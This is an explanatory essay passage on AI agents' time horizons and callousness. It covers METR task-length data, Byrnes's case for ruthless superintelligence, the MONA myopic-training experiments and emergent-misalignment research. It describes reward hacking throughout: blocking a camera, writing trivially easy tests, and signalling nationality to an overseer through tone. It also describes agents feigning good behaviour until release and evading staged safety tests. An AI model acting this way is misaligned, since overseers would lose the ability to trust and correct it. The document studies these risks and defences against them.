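| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 to 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | a work week |

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain because the model could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its margin of error as 5 to 66 hours. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite at that time took people eight hours or more.

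METR has since added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The work-week figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase each year.

Models do less well on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to decisions whose results take a long time to confirm, such as choosing a research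 direction, and a long training horizon would matter most for those decisions.

Figures from real workplaces are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeeded on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that some of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated.

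How long a task an agent can complete also depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 80% success at 4 hours in early 2026. Part of the gap is because METR times people who are new to each task, and someone who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. But Naam calculates that METR's trend would predict a task length 33 times OpenAI's figure, so familiarity can't explain the whole gap.

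These measurements are good evidence about some kinds of shortsightedness. An agent that acted without thinking, couldn't plan or kept repeating a failed fix would not get through a week's worth of debugging. But they don't measure discounting or the goal horizon, because an agent might finish the week's work either because it wants the product to succeed next year or because it has learned to carry out whatever task it is given.

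### Byrnes's case for ruthless superintelligence

Byrnes's February 2026 essay argues that the agents capable of the longest projects will be callous by default. An imaginary optimist in the essay objects that ruthlessness is a very specific thing to expect of a mind. Byrnes agrees that most things, such as a clod of dirt, are not ruthless. But a clod of dirt can't run an innovative company for years or invent a new science, and an AI that acted at random would practically never do so either. Something must therefore explain how a successful AI finds the right actions, and according to Byrnes, only two explanations work in practice.

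One is what Byrnes calls consequentialism, the search described earlier for ways to fulfil desires about the future. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work this way. They search for whatever scores best, so they will use any method that the score doesn't penalise. Byrnes thinks they would turn "it's good if the human is happy" into a reason to drug the human by force, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying."

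Developers have seen small versions of this for years. In one case, a student used simulated evolution to produce a program that played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. The program learned to win by default by choosing squares so far away that its opponent crashed.

The other explanation is imitation, which Byrnes credits for nearly all the abilities of today's language models and which doesn't make them ruthless by default. But people invented language, science and industry with much the same brains as their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa and no outside examples to imitate. Byrnes attributes this to the human brain's consequentialist learning and planning.

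This leaves two routes to superintelligence. If language models always depend mainly on imitation, Byrnes expects that they will never get far enough beyond human knowledge to become superintelligent, and that somebody will eventually build superintelligence from a different, consequentialist design. The other route is for somebody to make language models themselves consequentialist. Byrnes thinks that the first route is more likely, and that both lead to a ruthless AI unless researchers first discover how to prevent it.

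### What this implies about patience

Byrnes uses "ruthless" to mean lacking any concern for people for their own sake. That has no direct connection with patience. The noughts-and-crosses program had no concern for people, and it gave no weight to anything after the end of the game.

The work that Byrnes has in mind requires patience. Running a company for years involves giving things up now for the sake of later results. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, Byrnes considers the possibility that training might produce an AI with no real goals, and replies that developers want AIs that can achieve long-term goals in the real world and will keep doing research until they have them. The moon landing couldn't have happened unless somebody wanted it to, and the same should be true of other hard projects.

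If this is right, an AI would be callous because nobody knew how to make it care, but it would be patient because developers had worked hard to make it so. That supports a stronger conclusion than the three premises do, since it gives a reason to expect foresight in a callous AI. But the reason applies only to AIs built for long projects. A callous AI that answers customers' questions might have no goals beyond the current conversation.

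Patience would also make a callous AI more dangerous. Byrnes compares how two ruthless AIs would respond to people who ask for a plan to make superintelligence safe. One wants the people to be pleased with its answer in the short term, so it gives them a convincing plan that may be wrong. The other wants them to be pleased in the long term, which gives it a reason to take over the world and brainwash them.

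A long project might not require any single agent with long-term goals. Many workers in a company never think beyond this week, because somebody else sets the targets. One commenter suggested that people who could remember only the past hour might still invent things by taking careful notes. Byrnes disagreed, and imagined a succession of people trying to invent linear algebra, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. None of them would have time to absorb the earlier ideas well enough to add to them. Their difficulty is with learning rather than patience, so a system that remembered everything and cared only about finishing its current step wouldn't have it, as long as something else chose the steps well.

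### Objections and replies

Several commenters thought Byrnes was too quick to infer ruthlessness from planning, since humans plan and most of them care about at least some other people. Byrnes accepts that humans do both, and explains it by the social instincts evolution gave us. The human example suggests that an AI could probably do both too, but researchers don't yet know how to write a reward that would have the same effect as those instincts.

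One commenter doubted that the details of human instincts matter, arguing that people had to seem like trustworthy allies and that the easiest way to do so was to be trustworthy. Someone who only pretended to care about their friends would struggle to keep up the act and would lose them in the long run. The commenter suggested that developers could put AIs under similar pressure by having other AIs check for deception. Byrnes replied that most people find pretending tiring because it is emotionally unpleasant, not because it is intellectually hard, and that a clever AI could work out what its overseers were looking for and do that whenever they might be watching.

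Patience matters to this dispute because only an agent that values the future has much reason to protect its reputation. In the repeated game described earlier, a selfish player with γ = 0.99 earns the equivalent of 300 points by cooperating forever, and 104 by defecting against someone who then retaliates. But if it can prevent retaliation and keep earning 5 points a round, defecting is worth 500. Byrnes makes a similar point about laws and markets, which could keep callous AIs cooperative at first but would stop working once the AIs were powerful enough to do without people. A patient, callous AI might therefore behave well for years for reasons that would later disappear.

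Others questioned whether imitation and consequentialism are the only options. One commenter proposed that an AI could think for a long time, write down its best conclusions and train on them, becoming wiser with each round. Byrnes expects mistakes to build up instead, because each round would make the AI more confident in the errors of the last. The commenter answered, in effect, that a wiser AI might also be better at finding its own mistakes. Nobody in the discussion had evidence that settled this.

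Byrnes's prediction about reinforcement learning is at least partly testable, because he gave a commenter three examples of results that might change his mind. He would definitely be confused if an AI trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text to imitate, turned out not to be callous. He would probably be confused if a language model still wasn't callous after reinforcement learning had changed it so much that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language. He would maybe be confused if a model wasn't callous even though it produced results that its original training made almost impossible.

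In the most hopeful reply about AIs that keep learning after release, one commenter thought it more likely than not that developers could give a language model a good character and maintain it with further training, much as people interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have. Byrnes objected that an AI inventing new fields would need some external measure of success to learn from, and that over enough time this measure would matter more than anything the AI had learned from people. If so, the measure would also come to determine how far ahead the AI looked, and one that took years to show results would favour patience whether or not the AI still cared about anyone.

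## Training that produces shortsighted agents

Byrnes's argument that a callous AI would be patient applies only to AIs built for long projects, and developers train many other systems on results that arrive within seconds. A callous AI trained that way might mislead the person it was talking to, but it would have no reason to spend months preparing something worse. Some researchers want developers to make advanced agents shortsighted as a safety measure.

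### How training can leave out the future

The most direct ways to train a shortsighted agent are to lower the discount factor, γ, or shorten the episodes. At γ = 0, only the reward for the next action counts.

Developers can also reward each answer separately, as they often do when training chatbots. People rate single replies, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. The rating stays the same even if the reply leads someone into a bad decision a week later. That probably helps explain why chatbots flatter people and agree with their mistakes, since a pleasing reply earns its reward immediately.

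Late rewards may be too noisy to learn from, even when the objective counts them in full. Suppose a good choice at the start of a project adds 1 point to the final score, and each step of the project adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The random part of the score then has a standard deviation of about 3 over 10 steps and about 14 over 200 steps. To be reasonably sure that the choice helped, the agent would need to try each option about 80 times in the shorter project and about 1,600 times in the longer one. Lowering γ makes learning easier because the agent can ignore most of the later noise, so developers sometimes have a reason to train for the near term even when they want the agent to look further ahead.

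### Indifference to the future and failure to predict it

An agent that predicts the future badly may act much like one that doesn't value it. To distinguish them, we could tell both that spending 10 points now will return 100 points in 200 steps. The agent that predicts badly can use this information, but the agent with a low γ may already have known it and still won't wait.

More experience or a better model of the world should fix an agent's failure to predict the future, but neither would change an agent that predicted the future correctly and gave it no weight.

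Michael Cohen, an AI-safety researcher at UC Berkeley, has proposed training an agent to care only about reward within the current episode. In a podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy, he described putting the agent in a sealed room with a person, who must press a button that ends the episode before the door will open. The agent might understand how its advice would change the world outside, but the rewards it cared about would be settled before anything changed.

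An agent trained this way could still plan well within the time it cared about, like the agent discussed earlier that expects to be shut down. Its shortsightedness would limit harm that takes a long time to set up, but would do much less to prevent harm it could complete before the episode ended.

### Foresight from an overseer

An agent that ignores the future completely is not much use for long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way around this. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is a form of myopic training, which rewards an action only for its immediate or near-term results, but an overseer adds a second reward for actions that seem likely to be useful later. At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of:

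immediate reward + overseer's approval

The training leaves out later rewards, as it would with γ = 0. The overseer can be a person, a set of written rules or another AI. It has to judge the action by predicting its consequences, without waiting to see them.

MONA aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want, and the multi-step kind needs at least two actions that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments.

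Camera Dropbox is a small grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The episode ends when a camera sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. If the honest route takes 8 steps, it earns 0.92 points. If the cheating route takes 20, it earns 1.80, so an agent that counts points over the whole episode should cheat. An agent that counts only the next step loses 0.01 on either route, so it has no reason to prefer one. The overseer's approval then gives it a reason to take the honest route.

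*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from data the DeepMind team released. A neural network trained in the ordinary way cheated 91.5% of the time and did the job as intended 7.7% of the time. One trained with MONA never cheated and did the job as intended 99.9% of the time.

The other two environments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on tasks with two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, many with the same answer, so that bad code would pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on good tests that the researchers had kept back. One reason for caution is that the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise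 it was too good at the task to have much to learn.

In the remaining environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent soon made better decisions than were possible without using nationality, although its rewritten applications hardly ever mentioned nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the switch did not affect its performance.

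These tasks are small and artificial, but they show how an agent might have a long task horizon and a very short goal horizon, doing useful work over many steps while seeking only approval for the current one. The method does not make the agent care about people. A callous MONA agent would be a bit like an employee who is indifferent to the company and its customers and wants only to please the manager at this moment.

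### What MONA costs

MONA earns less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, because it doesn't try to maximise the total. It also can't easily discover good plans that the overseer wouldn't recognise. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty finding that move, because human overseers would have disapproved of it. They intend MONA for future systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They don't recommend it for today's systems, because they think developers can usually detect and correct reward hacking in them.

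The overseer also has to avoid basing approval on real outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of its writing, and the cheating returned. If an overseer waited for every plan to finish and based approval on the results, MONA would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

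MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. An agent could also win approval by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, but for a very capable agent the steps might have to be very small.

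Heath replaced perfect approval with learned approval, which is closer to what developers would have in practice. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to the cheating behaviour, and approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that nearly always fails has few chances to cheat, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe and slightly better evidence that it is hard to get right.

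### When learners reach past their horizon

MONA limits what training rewards, but it may not make an agent indifferent to what comes later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that even agents with γ = 0 can learn to give up reward now for more later.

Their test was a Prisoner's Dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

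| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent gets half a point more by defecting now, whatever it did last time. But an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. With γ = 0, the agent should ignore this long-run difference and defect.

Agents trained by a basic method almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer layer of selection called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to their settings. With large populations, many of the agents cooperated. Each learner still adjusted its behaviour only for immediate reward, but learners that had cooperated in earlier rounds tended to have higher scores when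 selection took place, so the outer layer copied them.

Some agents cooperated even without the outer layer. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, again with γ = 0. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. This happens because the agent usually repeats its last move, so its estimate for cooperating comes mostly from rounds that followed cooperation, and its estimate for defecting mostly from rounds that followed defection. It therefore compares 0 for cooperating with −0.5 for defecting, and cooperation looks at least as good.

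These agents acted as if they were patient, without having to think about the future, because the learning process favoured habits that brought rewards later. The same thing happened in a simulated news service, where the recommender was supposed only to predict what people would click. The outer layer made its predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further, which can make clicks easier to predict.

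Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice would benefit whichever learner came next. This brought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma down to nearly its original level in most cases, but cooperation stayed as high as 20% with small populations and frequent selection. The method didn't work well in the news service.

Commercial development also has outer layers of selection. Suppose a company trains several versions of a chatbot on ratings of single replies, releases them, and keeps whichever has the most subscribers after three months. No version was rewarded for anything later than its next reply, but the company is selecting for effects that take three months to appear. A few rounds of choosing between versions exert much less pressure than millions of training steps, so the effect may be small. It would grow if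 companies automated the choice and repeated it often.

### Goals that outlast their training

An agent might also come to want something that lasts longer than its episodes, like the earlier example of an agent that learns from one-day coding tasks to want software that works for years. Whether myopic training would prevent this depends largely on how much the longer-term goal reduces the agent's reward during training.

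Suppose an agent hopes to make people depend on it. Two replies would each earn 0.9 points of approval, but only the first would advance that goal. The agent picks the first, and because it loses no approval by doing so, training doesn't push it to change. If the first reply earned only 0.8, training would gradually push the agent towards the second. Myopic training therefore works against long-term goals mainly when they require sacrificing immediate reward. In one Camera Dropbox run, the DeepMind researchers started with an agent that already blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so. Blocking the camera sacrificed immediate reward because the overseer disapproved of it.

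If a clever agent had a long-term goal and knew it was in training, it might choose the most approved reply every time to avoid being changed, then pursue the goal after release. Heath cites earlier research that offers myopic training as a partial defence against this, because an agent that doesn't value anything after the current step has nothing to gain by waiting. This helps only if training produces such an agent. Language models first learn from human writing, which is full of people planning years ahead, so they may already have longer-term goals when later training begins. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with a "character" of its own might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

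Evolution is the usual example of a process that selected for one thing and produced agents that want another. It favoured genes that led to more descendants, but people use contraception, adopt other people's children and join celibate religious orders. Their ancestors didn't need to want descendants for their own sake, because people who wanted sex, food and status, and loved their children, tended to leave descendants anyway. Before reliable contraception, a desire for sex without children rarely reduced how many children someone had, so there was little selection against it.

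Human time horizons don't match the timescale of evolutionary selection either. A gene's success depends on what happens over many generations, yet people often can't wait a month for a larger reward. Some people also worry about nuclear waste leaking in 10,000 years, a problem that never affected their ancestors' reproduction.

The comparison with evolution is limited because evolution changes genes, which influence behaviour only indirectly, and the results take a generation to appear. Training adjusts the agent itself after every batch of attempts, so it can correct an unwanted goal much sooner once that goal reduces reward. But neither process can correct a goal that doesn't reduce fitness or reward while selection is going on. MONA's experiments don't show how often such goals would appear, because tasks with two steps or a 4-by-4 grid give an agent very little opportunity to form them.

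### Whether the shortsightedness would last

Developers who succeeded in making a shortsighted agent might not want to keep it that way. Customers will pay for agents that can finish a week's work, and developers have been quickly increasing the length of the tasks their agents can complete. Cohen said the agent in the sealed room would be inconvenient for some uses because it couldn't interact with the economy at high speed. The interviewer, Jakub Kraus, expected businesses to build AI without that constraint unless someone intervened.

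MONA would allow agents to do long tasks, so demand for such tasks doesn't by itself mean demand for patient agents. But a competitor's agent, trained on real outcomes, could find profitable strategies that no overseer would have approved. The more valuable those strategies are, the more profit a company gives up by continuing to train myopically.

An agent might also have its own reasons to become more patient, depending on how it discounts future rewards. Suppose it must choose on day 10 between 60 points immediately and 100 points on day 15. The table shows what the two rewards are worth to different agents on day 0 and on day 10.

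| Agent | Day 0: 60 points | Day 0: 100 points | Day 10: 60 points | Day 10: 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 20 | 25 | 60 | 50 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 36 | 46 | 60 | 77 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 60 | 33 |

On day 0, the hyperbolic agent wants to wait for the 100 points, but it can predict that on day 10 it will take the 60. It would gain by giving up as much as 5 points now to remove the choice. People do this when they lock savings in an account until retirement. An AI might edit its own settings or hand the decision to a more patient agent.

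The exponential agents have no such reason, because their preferences never reverse. On day 0, the value of the 60 points relative to the 100 is:

60γ^10 / 100γ^15 = 0.6 / γ^5

On day 10, the ratio is 60 / 100γ^5, which is the same. The agent with γ = 0.8 plans all along to take the smaller reward, takes it, and has no wish to stop itself. Its discounting gives it no reason to control its later behaviour, though it might want to for some other reason, such as preventing developers from changing its goals.

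A hyperbolic agent that could bind itself completely to its current preferences would become much more patient. Normally it values a reward due tomorrow 17% less than the same reward today, and that will still be true on day 100. But on day 0, it values a reward due on day 101 only about 1% less than one due on day 100. If it fixed its day 0 preferences, then on day 100 it would wait an extra day for a gain of about 1%.

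Self-binding can also make an agent less patient. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA in which the agent counts rewards from the current step and the next few. Suppose it always counts the next three. At step 2, it might give up 1 point to gain 5 points at step 5. At step 0, it counts the loss but not the gain, so it would prefer to stop itself from making that trade. An agent that counts only the current step has no such conflict, because it doesn't care what it does later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent of this kind has no incentive to control any later state or reward.

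A developer who wants an agent to stay shortsighted therefore has a reason to prefer exponential discounting, or no weight on the future at all, to hyperbolic discounting. Discounting could be harder to control in language models, since they learn from people, who tend to discount hyperbolically. A model that picked this up would stop being shortsighted only if it noticed the inconsistency and could act on it, but both seem increasingly likely as models improve.

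### Restricting agents that plan far ahead

If companies won't keep their agents shortsighted voluntarily, governments could require it. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and tightly control the resources needed to build them. The paper defines these agents as algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

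The argument begins with an agent that maximises its reward and knows that people might someday withhold it. Such an agent has a strong incentive to remove people's control over the reward. Even then, it could always use more energy to make an interruption slightly less likely, because the risk never falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues think other long-term planners would have similar incentives to deceive people and escape their control.

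They also doubt that safety tests would reveal the danger. Testers can't safely give a very capable agent a real chance to escape. If they stage a fake one, an agent that recognises the test can behave well until its release. Cohen expects staged tests to work for years on agents that can't recognise them, then fail on the first agent that can. This failure also requires a patient agent, since one that gives no weight to anything after the test has no reason to behave well to get released.

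Cohen thinks that some possible long-term planners would be magnificent, but that nobody knows how to build them reliably. He would relax the rules once somebody did. Until then, the proposed law would define these agents, estimate their capability from things that can be measured, and prohibit those above a certain level. Cohen and colleagues also call for mandatory reporting.

The definition would be hard to apply. It covers algorithms *designed* for long-term goals, so it might miss an agent that developed such goals from training on short tasks. It might also include an agent that completes week-long projects but wants only approval for its current step. Cohen described language models in the interview as a hybrid of imitation and rather weak reinforcement learning, and developers have relied more on reinforcement learning since then. A related proposal, *Position* (2025), would regulate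 AI agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out on their own. Those sequences would be easier to observe than how far ahead an agent's goals extend, but they are weaker evidence of what the agent wants.

So far, policymakers have treated long-term planning mainly as a warning sign. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities developers should consider when they look for serious risks. It doesn't prohibit developers from building models with this capability. A separate list covers a model's tendencies, such as disregard for people's fundamental rights. The code therefore treats foresight and lack of care as different sources of risk, which could be dangerous alone or together.

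A stricter American bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also restrict AI mostly according to its capability. It would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. In September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described the bill as forthcoming. Under the bill, a sufficiently capable AI would be illegal even if it cared only about the next five minutes, whereas Cohen and colleagues would let developers build it.

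## Whether language models pick up the human combination of traits

Discount factors, episode lengths and approval from an overseer all shape an agent through reward. But a language model first learns from human writing, where it could pick up recklessness along with callousness. Later training that made it callous might also make it reckless, even without an evolved niche linking the two traits. Byrnes expects imitation to keep language models from being ruthless by default, but further training can change that default.

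### How one trait could bring another

To predict what someone will write next, it helps to work out what kind of person they are. Suppose a model has learned from its reading that 100 typical characters divide up like this:

| | Patient | Reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 60 | 20 |
| Callous | 5 | 15 |

Before reading any text by a new character, the model should assign a 35% chance that the character is reckless. After a few callous remarks from the character, it should raise that to 75%, because 15 of the 20 callous characters are reckless. This holds even if the remarks don't mention patience or risk.

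Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples, might work in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes the persona selection model, a theory that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If fine-tuning changes that character's traits, its behaviour can change in situations the examples never covered.

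Whether a callous model is shortsighted depends on which callous characters it has learned. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) describes Machiavellianism as aimed at long-term gain. The survey described earlier found that real Machiavellians don't seem especially patient, but a model learns from what people write about them. Fiction also has plenty of villains who wait years for revenge. Training a model to be callous could therefore bring out a patient character just as easily as a reckless one.

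### Emergent misalignment

There is good evidence that training a model on a narrow task can change its character more broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes including the claim that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

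The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the code was almost identical in the two versions and only the apparent intention differed. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would secretly give people unsafe code.

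*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports that training a model on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance or even mathematics has the same effect as training it on bad code. The researchers also found a feature inside the model that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the model more misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment.

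The experiments most relevant to the link between callousness and recklessness train models on reckless advice. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models all became broadly misaligned, whether they were fine-tuned on risky financial advice or on advice about extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to unrelated questions 34.5% of the time after training on financial advice and 27.3% after training on sports advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers in a larger model rose from 0 to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice.

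These results look like the human combination in reverse, with recklessness bringing callousness, but the models may have learned to be bad advisers rather than to be reckless themselves, because advising someone to bet their savings also harms that person. Models trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, about as often as those trained on the sports advice, and wrong answers in mathematics need not be reckless. A fairer test would train a model to be careless only with its own money.

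*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a parallel from depression. The researchers trained models mostly on the actions of a depressed person, such as staying in bed. The models then also talked the way depressed people do, producing language about tiredness, failure and hopelessness in unrelated situations.

### Persona vectors

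Researchers can look for such links inside a model with persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. At each stage of processing, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can start from a description of a trait in ordinary language, collect the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and subtract one average from the other:

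v = average with the trait − average without it

Here v is the persona vector. To strengthen the trait in a working model, researchers add a multiple of v to its activations h:

new h = h + αv

A negative α weakens the trait. Researchers can also track how far fine-tuning has moved a model along v without asking the model about its character.

If a model links callousness with recklessness, its vectors for the two traits should point in partly the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. With a cosine of 0.5, moving the model 10 units towards callousness would also move it 5 units towards recklessness. Measuring that angle would be an easy first test, although a vector that detects a trait well isn't always good for changing it.

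The activation directions that produce broad misalignment seem to exist before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of these directions shared across four unrelated kinds of harmful training. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the harmful training produced misalignment up to 45.4% of the time.

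*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of similar features and found stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that models learn bad characters from human writing. However, fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, while fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Training on stories about villains may teach a model the character without making it act that way.

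### Doubts about a single bad character

A misaligned model doesn't always behave like one consistent person. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a model on six kinds of harmful data. Some versions that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, but others described themselves as aligned. Since a model's conduct doesn't always match its self-description, a model might also be callous without being reckless.

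Some of the reported effects may also be less robust than they look. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues repeatedly made models misaligned and then trained them back. The results depended heavily on superficial features of the data, and much of the apparent speed of recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. Such a model might act erratically, and a researcher could easily mistake that for the recklessness of a callous character.

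Reasoning can hide a change in a model's character. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it would take more resources or freedom than a task required. When the model answered immediately, it declined to do so 30 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. When it reasoned first, the difference was about 1 point. Its reasoning was about as well-behaved as its answers, so the model didn't seem to be concealing a bad plan.

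The trait Kaplan measured, self-interest, doesn't obviously go with shortsightedness. A character who collects resources for later is planning ahead, at least a little.

### The Dark Triad study

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (March 2026) comes closest to testing the human combination. Lulla, Collins and colleagues first studied 318 people and then tried to reproduce their dark traits in language models.

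The people completed questionnaires about the Dark Triad and empathy, judged 20 moral dilemmas, and chose whether to lie to another player for money. They also played two gambling games. In one, each pump of a balloon earned money, but the player lost that money if the balloon burst. Another game involved taking control of shared resources by stealth.

People with higher psychopathy scores reported less sympathy and more pleasure at others' pain. The researchers used a method that keeps only the useful predictors of each trait, and it kept none of the gambling measures for psychopathy. In this sample, lack of empathy was much more closely tied to psychopathy than risk-taking was. More Machiavellian people were, if anything, more willing to wait in one of the games, but the effect was tiny and could easily be zero.

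For the second part, Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Llama. They trained the models to strongly agree or strongly disagree with statements from personality questionnaires, whichever gave the higher score for a trait. They used only 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, although OpenAI's usage rules excluded 20 of the psychopathy statements for its models. They trained other versions on all three sets together or on the opposite answers.

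The table gives average results for the original models and two of the fine-tuned versions. On the empathy scale for reactions to others' pain, a lower score means more pleasure in that pain.

| Measure | Original | Machiavellian | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.96 |
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| Reactions to others' pain (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 2.89 |
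| Understanding others' feelings (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.63 | 3.84 |
| Accepted harm that serves a greater good | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| Accepted harm without such a justification | 22% | 54% | 50% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.53 |

The tests used different questions from the training, so the models had not just memorised their answers. Training on a few dozen statements of opinion also changed how they judged harm and how often they lied. Their reported understanding of other people's feelings barely changed, which resembles the human pattern of recognising distress without caring about it.

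Models trained to be Machiavellian scored higher on psychopathy than models trained to be psychopathic. This supports the idea that training a model on one unpleasant trait can also give it others.

But Lulla and colleagues did not measure impulsivity or discounting in the models. They dropped the balloon, gambling and resource games because these need feedback from one turn to the next and had predicted the traits poorly in people. The models' psychopathy scores are not a good substitute, since the psychopathy scale mixes statements about cruelty with statements about danger and being out of control. The reported averages don't show which of these the models agreed with.

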